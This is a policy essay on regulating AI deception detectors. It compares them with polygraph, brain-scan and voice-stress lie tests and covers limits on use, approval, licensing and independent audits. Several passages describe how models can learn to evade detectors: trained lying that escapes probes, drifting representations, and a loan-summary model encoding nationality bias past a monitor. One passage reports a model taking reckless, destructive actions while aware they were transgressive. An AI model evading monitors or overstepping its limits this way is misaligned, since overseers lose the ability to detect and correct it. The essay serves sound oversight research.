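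The U.S. Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 defines a lie detector as a device used to judge the honesty "of an individual", which American courts normally read as a human being. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), for example, a federal appeals court held that an AI system cannot be an inventor because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an "individual". A company can therefore test its chatbot for lies without complying with the Employee Polygraph Protection Act. But a detector that reads only text can also be run on employees' messages, and a company that used it that way might come under the Act. AI does not solve the old problems of testing people. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) reports critics' argument that AI analysis of speech, vocal stress and faces lacks scientific backing and will compound errors.

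Coercion was one reason for limiting polygraphs, because job applicants who refused a test could be turned down. A model has no job at stake, and nobody has shown that a lie detection test harms it. Testers who press a model to confess may get a false confession, but this is a problem with the test's accuracy rather than with fairness to the model.

Although a model has no private life either, testing it can expose the private lives of its users. In one invented conversation from FAR.AI's research, an AI system helps an activist plan a protest and knows that the company she is protesting against has obtained her personal data. To judge whether the system hid this from her, a reviewer has to read about both the leak and her plans. A real log would expose a real person in the same way. The 1988 Act lets a polygraph examiner disclose what a test revealed only to the person tested, anyone that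 person names in writing, the employer who requested the test, and courts or other authorities with a court order. A regulator could similarly restrict who sees flagged conversations without limiting the test itself.

Inaccuracy still matters, and it is especially hard to measure for strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. The paper contrasts an opossum, which plays dead by instinct, with a poker player, who bluffs because of what an opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice may be more like the opossum, so a detector that catches it might still miss a model that deceives strategically. A mistake also has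 wider effects than it did with polygraphs, because a wrong verdict on a model applies to every copy.

The argument that tests displace human judgement is less persuasive for AI. Canada's Supreme Court excluded polygraph evidence partly because judges and jurors need no expert to decide whom to believe, but nobody has a lifetime's experience of telling when a model is lying. Someone still has to answer for the decision to release a model, though, whatever the detector's score. The 1988 Act forbids examiners to recommend whether to employ a person. Similarly, regulators could let a seller report what its detector found but forbid it to recommend releasing the model.

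Without concerns about coercion and privacy, the case for limits depends mostly on how well detectors work. Regulators should therefore set a date to review each limit and relax it if the evidence improves.

### Why a clean result is more dangerous than an alarm

Congress worried mainly about honest employees who failed a polygraph. If a detector wrongly flags an honest model, the developer loses time and perhaps sales, but it has a reason to challenge the result and can do so by repeating the test thousands of times and examining the model's internals. When a detector wrongly clears a deceptive model, however, the detector's seller, the developer and the customer all get the result they wanted. The people the model later harms do not know about the test, so they cannot challenge it.

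False reassurance may also become more common. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models are showing less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls the ability to monitor models central to the company's safety arguments, but predicts that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent. A reasoning judge will probably raise fewer alarms when it has less reasoning to read, and a developer could mistake that decline for evidence that its models are becoming more honest.

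### Eight uses and a limit for each

The table lists eight uses, roughly from the lowest stakes to the highest. "No sole reliance" means the decision must be justified without the detector's result.

| Use | Limit | Argument for it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting output for human review | None, but human follow-up if the software also blocks output | A false alarm wastes little time | Staff to review blocked work |
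| Debugging a model | None | Engineers can check each clue before acting on it | Hours lost on false leads |
| Training a model | No use of the same detector as evidence about that model | Training can teach a model to evade it | A second detector, kept out of training |
| Choosing a model to buy | None for private buyers, no sole reliance for public bodies | People can't take their business to another tax office | Slower purchasing |
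| Evidence in a safety case | No sole reliance | Nobody knows how often detectors miss hidden aims | More evidence to collect |
| Deciding to release a model | No sole reliance, and a named person decides | One wrong pass affects every user | Later or narrower releases |
| Legal safe harbour | Prohibition | Victims would lose their claims when the detector failed | Less reason to test |
| Public certificate of honesty | No public claim | Readers can't check it | Developers of honest models lose a simple way to say so |

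Sorting output for review is the easiest use of a detector to defend. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to trigger automated safeguards or human review, but warns that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the output that the detector did not flag, because otherwise they won't learn what it misses.

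Even an uncertain reading of a model's internals can help engineers debug it. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that analysis of its internals indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. An engineer might fix that problem differently if the model had acted out of ignorance. But an engineer who keeps changing a model until the detector stops flagging it is in effect training the model against the detector, and the limit on training should then apply.

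Buying decisions can harm suppliers as well as the public. A public body that rejects a model because a deception test flagged it should give the supplier the result and a chance to reply, much as the 1988 Act requires employers to do for employees.

### Training a model with a detector

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Deception Team at FAR.AI, 2026) makes the strongest argument for using detectors widely. Developers can't rely on tests of a model's aims if the model may be deceiving the testers. With a reliable lie detector, they could find a failure, change the training and test again, as engineers do with other products.

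FAR.AI tested one way of doing this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, published in June 2026. Developers often train a model by having raters choose the better of two answers and rewarding the model for answers like the chosen ones. A rater fooled by a lie may prefer it to the truth, which teaches the model to lie. In the study, an activation probe sent suspicious answers to a careful, expensive rater and the rest to a cheap one. The researchers simulated both raters. The cheap rater preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, while the expensive rater preferred a flagged lie only about 12% of the time.

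The researchers trained Meta's Llama models of five sizes, with the probe set to catch 99% of the lies in the data that the raters saw. After training, 34% of answers from the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, were lies that the probe did not flag, compared with 14% from the largest, with 405 billion. Larger models did better, though they might have been expected to do worse because they can learn a rater's weaknesses more thoroughly. The improvement held without the largest model, which the researchers trained only once.

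However, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* attributes part of the decline to the larger models being less deceptive before the final stage of training, rather than to the probe. A rate of 14% is still about one answer in seven, although the test conversations all gave the model something to hide.

The probe's rate of false alarms also depended heavily on its training data. When the researchers trained it on the same kind of conversation used in the test and set it to catch 90% of lies, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9% from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Probes trained on other data flagged 3.7% to 14% of the honest Llama answers and 43% to 67% of the honest Qwen answers. At the highest of those rates, two-thirds of honest answers would go to the expensive rater, and the method would save little money. The researchers did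 not test models that write out their reasoning. They also point out that every lie was visible in the text of the conversation, so a monitor that read the text would have outperformed the probe.

Training a model with a detector can make the detector useless for testing that model later. A model that is penalized whenever the detector flags a lie can avoid the penalty by telling the truth or by lying in a way the detector misses. The detector flags nothing in either case, so it can't show which the model has learned. An earlier FAR.AI study, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), found both outcomes. Under one training method, models lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than 80% of lies, but more than 85% of the time when it caught only 60% to 70%. The models that still lied almost always escaped the detector when the researchers tested them with it at the setting used in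 training.

Smith and colleagues describe another example, in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded bias towards certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of the disfavoured nationalities in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. The model may not have intended to deceive anyone, but a clean result from that monitor would still have been no evidence of fair treatment.

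Keeping a detector out of training does not fully protect it. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal representations can drift during training until a probe no longer recognises deception, even if the training never penalises the model for triggering the probe. But the paper found that a strong enough penalty, combined with a limit on how far training can change the model, can produce honest models.

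A ban on training with detectors would therefore rule out a promising method. A better rule would let developers train with a detector but forbid them to cite that detector, or a closely related one, as evidence about the resulting model. They would have to keep at least one different detector out of training and validate it again afterwards. The second detector adds cost and may miss some of the same cases as the first.

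### Citing a clean result in a release decision

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy. Cooney and colleagues sketch how a detector's miss rate might support a claim in a safety case, such as the claim that a model has no goal of copying itself out of the company's control. The developer would have to deal with the problems already described, of verifying beliefs and of models that recognise a test, and also show that the testers put as much pressure on the detector as training a leading model would. Cooney and colleagues do not expect that anyone can make this argument with high confidence yet.

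The two invented products from the disclosure sheet show how a rule against sole reliance would work. The developer of Corvid 70B wants to release version 5.0. It asks the model 200 questions about hidden aims, and the detector, Plumbline 2.1, flags none of the answers. A draft memo concludes that the model is honest and recommends release. The rule would require the developer to do five things.

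1. State exactly what the result is supposed to show. "Corvid is honest" is too vague. "Corvid has no hidden aim that would lead it to sabotage its users' work" is a claim that other evidence can support or contradict.
2. Show that the detector applies. Plumbline's sheet covers only version 4.1 of Corvid and excludes hidden aims, so the 200 clean answers say nothing about this claim. The developer needs a detector validated on version 5.0 with models that conceal their aims.
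3. Disclose every run and any use of the detector in training. If engineers adjusted Corvid after alarms on 12 earlier drafts, a clean result on the thirteenth is weak evidence.
4. Remove the result from the safety case and check whether the remaining evidence still justifies release. If it does not, the developer is relying solely on the detector, however many other documents it attaches.
5. Have a named person make the decision and record the reasons, including what would lead the company to withdraw the model.

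An employer can satisfy the 1988 Act's "sole basis" rule by pointing to almost anything else in an applicant's file. The fourth requirement closes this gap. For Corvid, the other evidence must be sufficient on its own and should be unlikely to fail for the same reason as the detector. A second probe trained on the same lies would add little. Useful evidence might include months of closely supervised work, attempts by outsiders to provoke sabotage, and technical limits on what Corvid can do without human approval.

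Reliance on a detector can also be hidden inside a longer argument. In a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals, or that it could deceive well enough to invalidate the company's evidence. Any developer that uses behavioural tests must make a judgement like the second one, because a sufficiently deceptive model could pass every test. If Corvid's developer based that judgement only on a detector's clean result, its whole safety case would depend on the detector, even if it cited 100 behavioural tests. An official should therefore remove the result from every step of the argument, not just the conclusion.

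The rule should also cover alarms. If the detector had flagged three of Corvid's answers, the developer would have to investigate the cause before release, and could not keep repeating the test until the alarms disappeared. The alarms alone would not prove the model deceptive.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls for investment in monitoring models' written reasoning, but recommends that developers use this monitoring alongside other safety methods because it misses some misbehaviour.

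A serious objection to the rule is that there may be no adequate substitute for a detector. FAR.AI's Deception Team finds it very difficult to see how developers could become highly confident in a model's aims without effective lie detection. Months of good behaviour are weak evidence if a model behaves perfectly whenever it might be caught. Without a detector, the developer would have to argue that the model could do little damage even if it were deceptive, and the team doubts that current methods of control can guarantee this. The rule could therefore delay an honest model or confine it to narrow uses, such as work inside the company with no internet access, which would be a real loss to customers. But the alternative is to release a powerful model based on a test with an unknown miss rate, and even FAR.AI's team considers it risky to rely on lie detection alone for models that developers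 do not fully trust.

### Safe harbours and public certificates

A legal safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a stated condition. A legislature might offer one to developers whose models pass a lie detector, to encourage testing. Without some protection, a developer may prefer not to test, since a claimant could use any alarm against the developer in court.

But if a deceptive model passed the test and then harmed someone, the safe harbour would block the victim's claim because the detector had missed the deception. It would also give developers a reason to choose the detector least likely to raise an alarm. A legislature should therefore not grant immunity for a clean result. It could still encourage testing by providing that an alarm alone does not prove negligence if the developer investigated it properly and kept the records.

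People who see a public certificate cannot question the evidence behind it, and they may rely on it long after the developer has changed the model. Regulators should therefore stop companies from telling the public that a detector has shown a model to be "honest" or "aligned". Companies could still publish the detector's results with its error rates and the kinds of lie it covers. This would disadvantage a developer whose model really is more honest than its rivals', because it would have to advertise that with figures most customers will find hard to use. A regulator could lift the restriction once outside testers had measured how often the detector misses capable models trained to hide their aims from it, and found that rate low enough to support the certificate's wording.

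## Approval before sale, licensing and independent audit

Limits on use restrict what customers can do with a product. A government can also act earlier by checking the product before it goes on sale, the people who operate it, or the company that relies on its results. Legal scholars made the best-known proposal of this kind for lie detection when brain scans first went on sale for that purpose.

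### The proposal to treat brain scans like drugs

In 2007 Greely and the neuroscientist Judy Illes proposed banning brain-based lie detection outside research until its sellers had proved it safe and effective. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the same proof before a company may sell a new drug. Two American companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, were already marketing brain scans as lie tests. Greely and Illes noted that No Lie MRI based its sales forecasts on a price of $1,800 a test.

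Greely argued for a ban because of the harm a bad test does. He said society can tolerate exaggerated claims for beer, used cars and firms that "name" stars because those products do little damage even if they do little good. A lie test that doesn't work can ruin an innocent person or clear a guilty one, and it has no benefits to offset those harms. Greely called himself agnostic about whether brain scans would be useful ten years later. He would have banned the polygraph on the same grounds, but thought it was too well established to get rid of.

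A trial before sale could have exposed a serious problem at Cephos, which announced in 2005 that its lie detection service would be more than 90% accurate. Andrew Kozel, whose method the company used, and his colleagues later tested it on volunteers for whom it had already worked once. *fMRI Lie Detection* (Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2014) reports that the method flagged everyone who had committed a mock crime, but also 67% of those who had not.

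Greely listed the questions the proposal left open. Which level of government and which agency should judge the tests? What do "safe" and "effective" mean for a lie detector? How many people should a trial include, and what kinds of people? How accurate must a test be, and who should pay?

Critics mostly addressed the last two. Farah and colleagues declined to support a general ban because the accuracy needed depends on the use. Someone checking whether a date is honest and an interrogator questioning a terrorist suspect need different standards, so restrictions should be proportional to the stakes. They also wanted public funding for the research, with attention to scientists' ties to the sellers. In 2013, Daniel Langleben, whose research the company No Lie MRI had built on, and the law professor Jane Moriarty suggested that several government agencies might have to sponsor impartial trials.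 The legal scholar Frederick Schauer objected to applying scientific standards of proof at all. He argued that courts have to decide whom to believe with whatever evidence they have, and that excluding flawed science makes them rely more on worse methods.

Congress never adopted the proposal, probably in part because no agency had a clear duty to act. The FDA regulates devices intended for medical use, and a lie test does not diagnose anything. Another reason is that judges blocked the most visible use, rejecting brain-scan evidence in at least three American cases between 2010 and 2012. In one, Cephos had scanned a defendant accused of healthcare fraud three times and discounted the scan that indicated deception because, it said, he was tired. The court noted that no suitable standards controlled how the company ran the test. Neither company became a large business, so legislators never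 faced a scandal. But the courts protected only people on trial, and an employer or spouse could still have bought a scan.

### Whether approval would suit AI detectors

The strongest argument for requiring approval before AI lie detectors are sold is that buyers can't learn from experience whether one works. The same is true of many medicines, since people recover from colds whether or not their pills work, and this is one reason governments don't leave customers to judge medicines for themselves. Requiring approval would also force somebody to run the expensive trials that no single customer will pay for, and it would let a seller with a good product prove that it is better than a rival's that is only well marketed.

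Greely claims that an ineffective test does only harm. This is less convincing for AI monitors, since even a weak signal can save reviewers time. The claim does apply to a detector used to clear a model for release, because a worthless test there produces only false reassurance.

Approval also requires a test for the product to pass. A regulator could write one now for a tool that flags suspicious output, but nobody has an adequate test for a tool said to show what a model believes. Requiring approval for that second kind of tool would amount to a ban until the science improves. Greely accepted that result for brain scans. An official who wants it for AI should say so, because a company could otherwise spend years preparing an application that no evidence could get approved.

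Medical device approval suggests the likely cost and delay. In the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA charged $540,783 to review an application for a high-risk device, with a large discount for small companies, and by law it has 180 days for the review. A detector's customers might replace the model it was reviewed for before such a review ended. But since 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and a manufacturer that follows the plan doesn't need to apply again for those changes. A detector's approval could include a similar plan, requiring the seller to rerun an agreed test for each new model and withdraw the detector for any model on which it fails.

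Small companies have reason to fear a requirement for approval before sale. In a 2017 study of high-risk medical devices, the economist Ariel Stern found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device waited 34% (about 7.2 months) longer than those that followed. Small firms were less likely to go first. But the technology's novelty did not explain most of the delay, and approval was considerably faster where the FDA had published objective guidelines. A regulator could therefore avoid much of the harm to newcomers by publishing its test before requiring anyone to pass it.

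A bigger problem is that the most consequential detectors may never be sold, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic can build their own and use them on their own models. A law that covers only sales would burden the start-ups that offer an independent check while leaving developers free to rely on any detector. Regulators could avoid this by requiring approval for each use of a detector, whether the developer bought it or built it. They could approve a detector for monitoring agents but not for supporting a release decision, just as they already approve drugs for particular illnesses.

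The European Union's AI Act already requires checks before sale for some lie detectors. Under Article 43, the provider of a polygraph-like system for police or border authorities will assess its own compliance, with no outside body involved. This is quick and cheap, but the provider has the most to gain from a favourable result.

### What licensing did for the polygraph

Almost half of American states licensed polygraph examiners when Greely surveyed the law. Applicants typically have to complete an approved course, conduct supervised tests, and pass an examination and a background check. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act also requires examiners who test private employees to hold any required state licence and carry a bond or liability insurance of at least $50,000.

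A few of these licensing schemes may outlaw brain-scan lie tests, apparently by accident. They forbid unlicensed people from detecting lies, and they offer licences only to polygraph examiners. Some also require the instrument to record heart and breathing patterns, which excludes voice stress analysers and would exclude a far better device that measured something else. An AI law that reserved deception tests for licensed users of activation probes would similarly exclude reasoning judges and any later method that replaced both.

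Licensing might improve accuracy if examiners' skill matters. Differences in skill could explain part of the wide variation in error rates between the studies in OTA's 1983 review. But training can't strengthen the link between sweating and lying. There seems to be no careful comparison of error rates in states that license examiners and states that don't. In other occupations, a 2015 White House review of 12 studies found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two.

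Licensing examiners gives the polygraph test credibility that it may not deserve. A job applicant who sees an examiner's state certificate could reasonably conclude that the state considers polygraphs sound, even though officials have checked only that the examiner took a training course.

Operators matter a great deal in an audit, because the auditor chooses the detector, the questions and the threshold, and then interprets the result. They matter less when software calculates the score and a company only reads the alerts. If governments license anyone in this field, it should be the auditors who run the tests and sign the reports.

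### What the new AI laws require of auditors

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. It doesn't require them to hire any. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual outside audits.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The law sets no standard for the monitoring that would reveal such an incident, so a developer with a poor detector will have fewer incidents to report than one with a good detector, and may look safer.

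New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

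The White House accord of September 2026 moves faster but is voluntary. The six signatories are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to form internal safety teams. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards for checking those controls are settled.

No recognised performance standard yet exists for AI lie detectors, so none of these measures can require auditors to apply one. The auditor or the developer will choose the tool, and an auditor in Illinois could follow a careful procedure and still clear a deceptive model.

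Rules about who may audit are more developed than rules about tools. An international standard published in 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. It will probably make those certificates more consistent, but not extend them to the models themselves. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The British government's 2025 roadmap for AI assurance favoured certifying individual professionals first, because there were too few agreed standards for accrediting whole firms.

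New York City defines independence more strictly. Since 2023, employers there have needed an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, and nobody who helped develop, distribute or use the tool may carry out the audit. However, employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had concluded that it didn't apply to them. An audit law for AI developers should not let them decide for themselves that a model is outside its scope.

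Auditors' reports also need enough detail for readers to judge them. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every evaluation report state who the auditor is, what the evaluation covered, how it worked, what access the auditor had, how the integrity of the process was protected, and who reviewed the result. The Canadian government has published similar principles in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. Developers prefer more flexibility. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of leading AI companies, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" as a complement to the companies' own. That wording lets companies decide when an outside assessment is appropriate, a choice that an audit law removes.

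### Auditors paid by the companies they test

An auditor that depends on its client's money has a reason to be lenient, and the reason is stronger if it also sells the client other services. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred accounting firms from selling many other services, such as designing financial computer systems, to public companies they audit.

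The best evidence that it matters who pays an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment with 473 plants, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random to about half the plants, paid those auditors from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants went on to pollute less. The repeat measurements were an important part of the scheme, and they're easier to arrange for an AI model than for a chimney, because a second auditor can test an identical copy of the model.

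Apollo Research evaluates developers' models for deception and also sells a monitoring product, Watcher. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out four rules for the company. It refuses work if payment depends on the result, and it declines work that would misrepresent its research. It accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer out of that developer's evaluation. It generally asks the organisations it evaluates to pay a market price, at least until the field finds a better way to fund evaluators.

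These are sensible rules, and the ban on payment by result removes the most obvious incentive. But Apollo published them before it launched Watcher, and they don't mention product sales. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025 and also promotes Watcher. A finding that models scheme could make monitoring products easier to sell, while a harsh report could lose Apollo a customer. Nothing suggests that either incentive has influenced its results. Still, a rule like the one Congress imposed on accountants would make Apollo choose, for each developer, between evaluating its models and selling it Watcher.

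### Apollo's pilot inside OpenAI

An independent audit is of little use if the auditor lacks access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough, because a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September 2026.

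OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots in November with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months at OpenAI. They would investigate whether training gives models a reason to subvert oversight, whether tests can bring this behaviour out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The answer to the last question will affect the market for monitoring products, including Apollo's.

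OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right Apollo calls "meta-transparency". This proved useful within three weeks of the announcement, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI has said that the pilot gives Apollo access to models, training records and monitoring information, with staff support and computing power.

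Outsiders can't yet tell which account is more accurate, but they at least know there is a dispute and will read Apollo's final report with it in mind. Without the right to describe the limits of its assessment, Apollo might have had to publish a narrow assessment that readers mistook for a broad one.

Transluce has different terms, which it describes in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

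| Term | Transluce's six-week pilot |
|---|---|
| Payment | None from OpenAI, which covers computing costs, equipment and workspace |
| Staff | OpenAI must approve each person, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
| Access | A handful of models, including one used only inside OpenAI, with their unedited reasoning. OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |
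| Disputes | Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings |

Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but OpenAI still controls who gets access, what they see and part of what they publish. Transluce will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

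NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers say the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the pilots because nobody was forcing OpenAI to run them. OpenAI maintains that the pilots satisfy the White House accord, which he finds plausible. If so, a company can meet the accord while sharply limiting its assessor's access.

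OpenAI has reasonable interests here. Evaluators with the same access as employees could leak trade secrets or reveal a weakness that attackers could use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is normal practice in computer security. A regulator could respect these interests and still set some terms in advance. The developer could redact secrets but not conclusions. The auditor could always publish what it had asked to see and what the developer had refused to show. The regulator would receive the full report immediately, and any delay in publication to allow for repairs would end on a set date, even if the repairs were unfinished.

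An audit's scope should depend on what the developer wants people to believe. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. For example, if a developer says its monitors would catch a model sabotaging its successor, the auditor needs access to those monitors and to the successor's training. A developer that refuses this access should have to withdraw the claim.

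### Choosing between the options

Those who would rely on general law alone have a good case. A rule that sellers must hold evidence for their claims covers all detectors, including kinds not yet invented. It needs no legal definition of a lie detector and no new agency. It lets useful but imperfect monitors stay on the market, and it gives no product an official seal that customers might trust too much. Its weakness is that an agency usually acts only after somebody complains, and customers who have been falsely reassured don't know that they have a reason to complain.

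Accreditation means that an official body checks whether a laboratory is competent and independent enough to run tests. Its main advantage is that good testing practice changes more slowly than detectors do. A laboratory that knows how to verify a model's beliefs, hide its test data and fix thresholds in advance can test next year's products as well as this year's. The United States already has a suitable body in NIST, which runs a national programme for accrediting laboratories. The danger, as with polygraph licensing, is that an accredited laboratory could accurately measure a detector's performance on lies that don't resemble the ones that matter.

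The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

| Option | Main costs | Speed | The error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | A trial and a review for each product | Months, and longer for a new kind of product | Keeping a useful detector off the market |
| Licensing of operators | Courses, examinations and fees | Slow to set up, then routine | Lending the state's credit to a doubtful method |
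| Accreditation of testers | Inspecting laboratories, and test fees | A year or more to set up, then weeks per test | Careful measurement of the wrong thing |
| Annual audit of developers | Expert staff and secure access | Once a year, while models change every few weeks | Mistaking a narrow or friendly audit for a thorough one |
| General law alone | Little until an agency opens a case | Sellers can start at once, but correction comes after the harm | Leaving false claims in place because nobody notices |

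The right choice depends on who relies on the result. If a company buys a monitor to help its own engineers, general law and a disclosure sheet are enough, because a bad purchase mostly hurts the buyer and the engineers can check the alarms. When a detector's result supports a legally required audit or a decision to release a model, the public bears the risk. For those uses, a regulator should require a test by an accredited laboratory. The regulator should assign the laboratory at random and pay it from a fund to which sellers and developers contribute. The laboratory's report would serve as approval only for the use and model tested.

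Anyone could still sell a new detector for monitoring while collecting evidence for the more demanding uses, so the scheme would not halt development. Charging every company the same fee for the fund would favour incumbents somewhat, because the smallest companies would find it hardest to pay. The regulator could avoid this by basing contributions on revenue.

The most serious practical objection is that few organisations can currently test whether a model is deceiving its developer, and several of them take money from developers, sell products, or both. If Illinois excluded all of these in 2028, its audits might go to large accounting firms that have no financial conflicts but know little about activation probes. A state could temporarily let specialists with declared conflicts advise on an audit, while an auditor without conflicts chooses the tests and signs the report. Illinois would also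 need to publish its criteria in 2027, so that laboratories have a year to hire staff and apply for accreditation before the first audits begin.

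## Acting against false claims

Approval schemes and audits cover only products that someone submits. For other products, a regulator has to find a false claim that is already winning customers, prove it false and choose a remedy. Governments have done this with bomb detectors, weapons scanners and an AI advertising service, often years after the first warning. With voice-based lie detectors, in most cases they proved the claims false but then took no action against the seller.

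### Voice stress analysers in an Oklahoma jail

Voice stress analysers are programs that look for signs of stress in a speaker's voice. Their makers say that tiny tremors change when a person tries to deceive. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research arm, paid for a field test of two of them: the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA), from the American company NITV, and Layered Voice Analysis (LVA), from the Israeli company Nemesysco. The institute's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008) describes how researchers asked 319 men who had been in the Oklahoma County jail for less than a day about their recent use of five drugs, then compared the answers with urine tests.

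The urine tests gave the researchers an independent record of who had lied, which testers of AI detectors rarely have. The men also had a reason to lie. This answered the makers' usual objection that laboratory volunteers show no stress because they have nothing to lose.

On average, the two voice stress programs, LVA and CVSA, caught 15% of the lies and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the truthful answers, a balanced accuracy of about 0.53. LVA caught 21% of the lies and CVSA caught 8%. The companies could not easily blame the testers, because both had approved the questions and the format, and their own certified examiners also read the output. The full report, *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis*, adds that novices and experts often read the same output differently.

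One finding favoured the sellers. Only 14% of the men lied about recent drug use, compared with 40% in an earlier survey at the same jail without the software. The comparison is rough, since the earlier survey questioned different men and took four times as long, but it fits the argument that polygraphs deter lying. Such an effect might fade once people learned that the machine doesn't work.

### A sworn statement and a growing customer list

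By then, NITV's executive director had already conceded in a sworn declaration in 2002 that "the CVSA is not capable of lie detection", as Walker reports in *A Guilty Voice*. The director said that buyers should use it only as an investigative device. The declaration was part of a lawsuit over a case in Escondido, California, where police used the CVSA in 1998 while questioning three teenage boys about the murder of a 12-year-old girl, the sister of one of them. Officers told two of the boys that the machine showed they were lying, and according to the families' lawyers, this led them to say falsely that they had taken part. Prosecutors dropped the charges after the girl's blood was found on another man's sweatshirt, and the families sued the police and NITV.

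Police departments were told something different. ABC News found that the machine sold for $10,000 with claims of 98% accuracy, according to a summary by the journalists' association IRE. NITV settled with the families in 2005 for an undisclosed sum, without admitting liability. Its website then still called the machine more effective than a polygraph at showing whether someone was lying, according to Soto's *Interrogation Machine's Maker Settles Crowe Suit* (2005). An official could have made a strong case by comparing the website with the sworn declaration, without testing anything, but the FTC does not appear to have brought one.

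The negative evidence did not stop sales. NITV claimed more than 1,400 police customers at the time of the jail study. In 2014, an association of CVSA users put the number at nearly 1,800 in an article quoted by Language Log's *More deceptive statements about Voice Stress Analysis*. About ten years later, Walker found a figure of more than 2,700 on NITV's website. These figures come from the company and an association of its product's users, and they may include departments that no longer use the machine. NITV says that the science is sound and that the polygraph industry is behind the research against it.

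California's prisons used the CVSA to judge prisoners' complaints about guards. One prisoner accused guards of beating him, and medical staff had documented his injuries. The prison dismissed his complaint because the machine indicated deception in one of his six answers, according to Government Technology's *California Prisons Bar Use of Lie Detector Technology*. A lawyer who reviewed such cases told reporters that staff also dismissed complaints when prisoners refused the test, and even when they passed it. The state's prison department banned the machine on 16 August 2024 (Prison Legal News, *California Prisons Ban High-Tech Lie Detector*, 2024), 22 years after NITV's sworn declaration.

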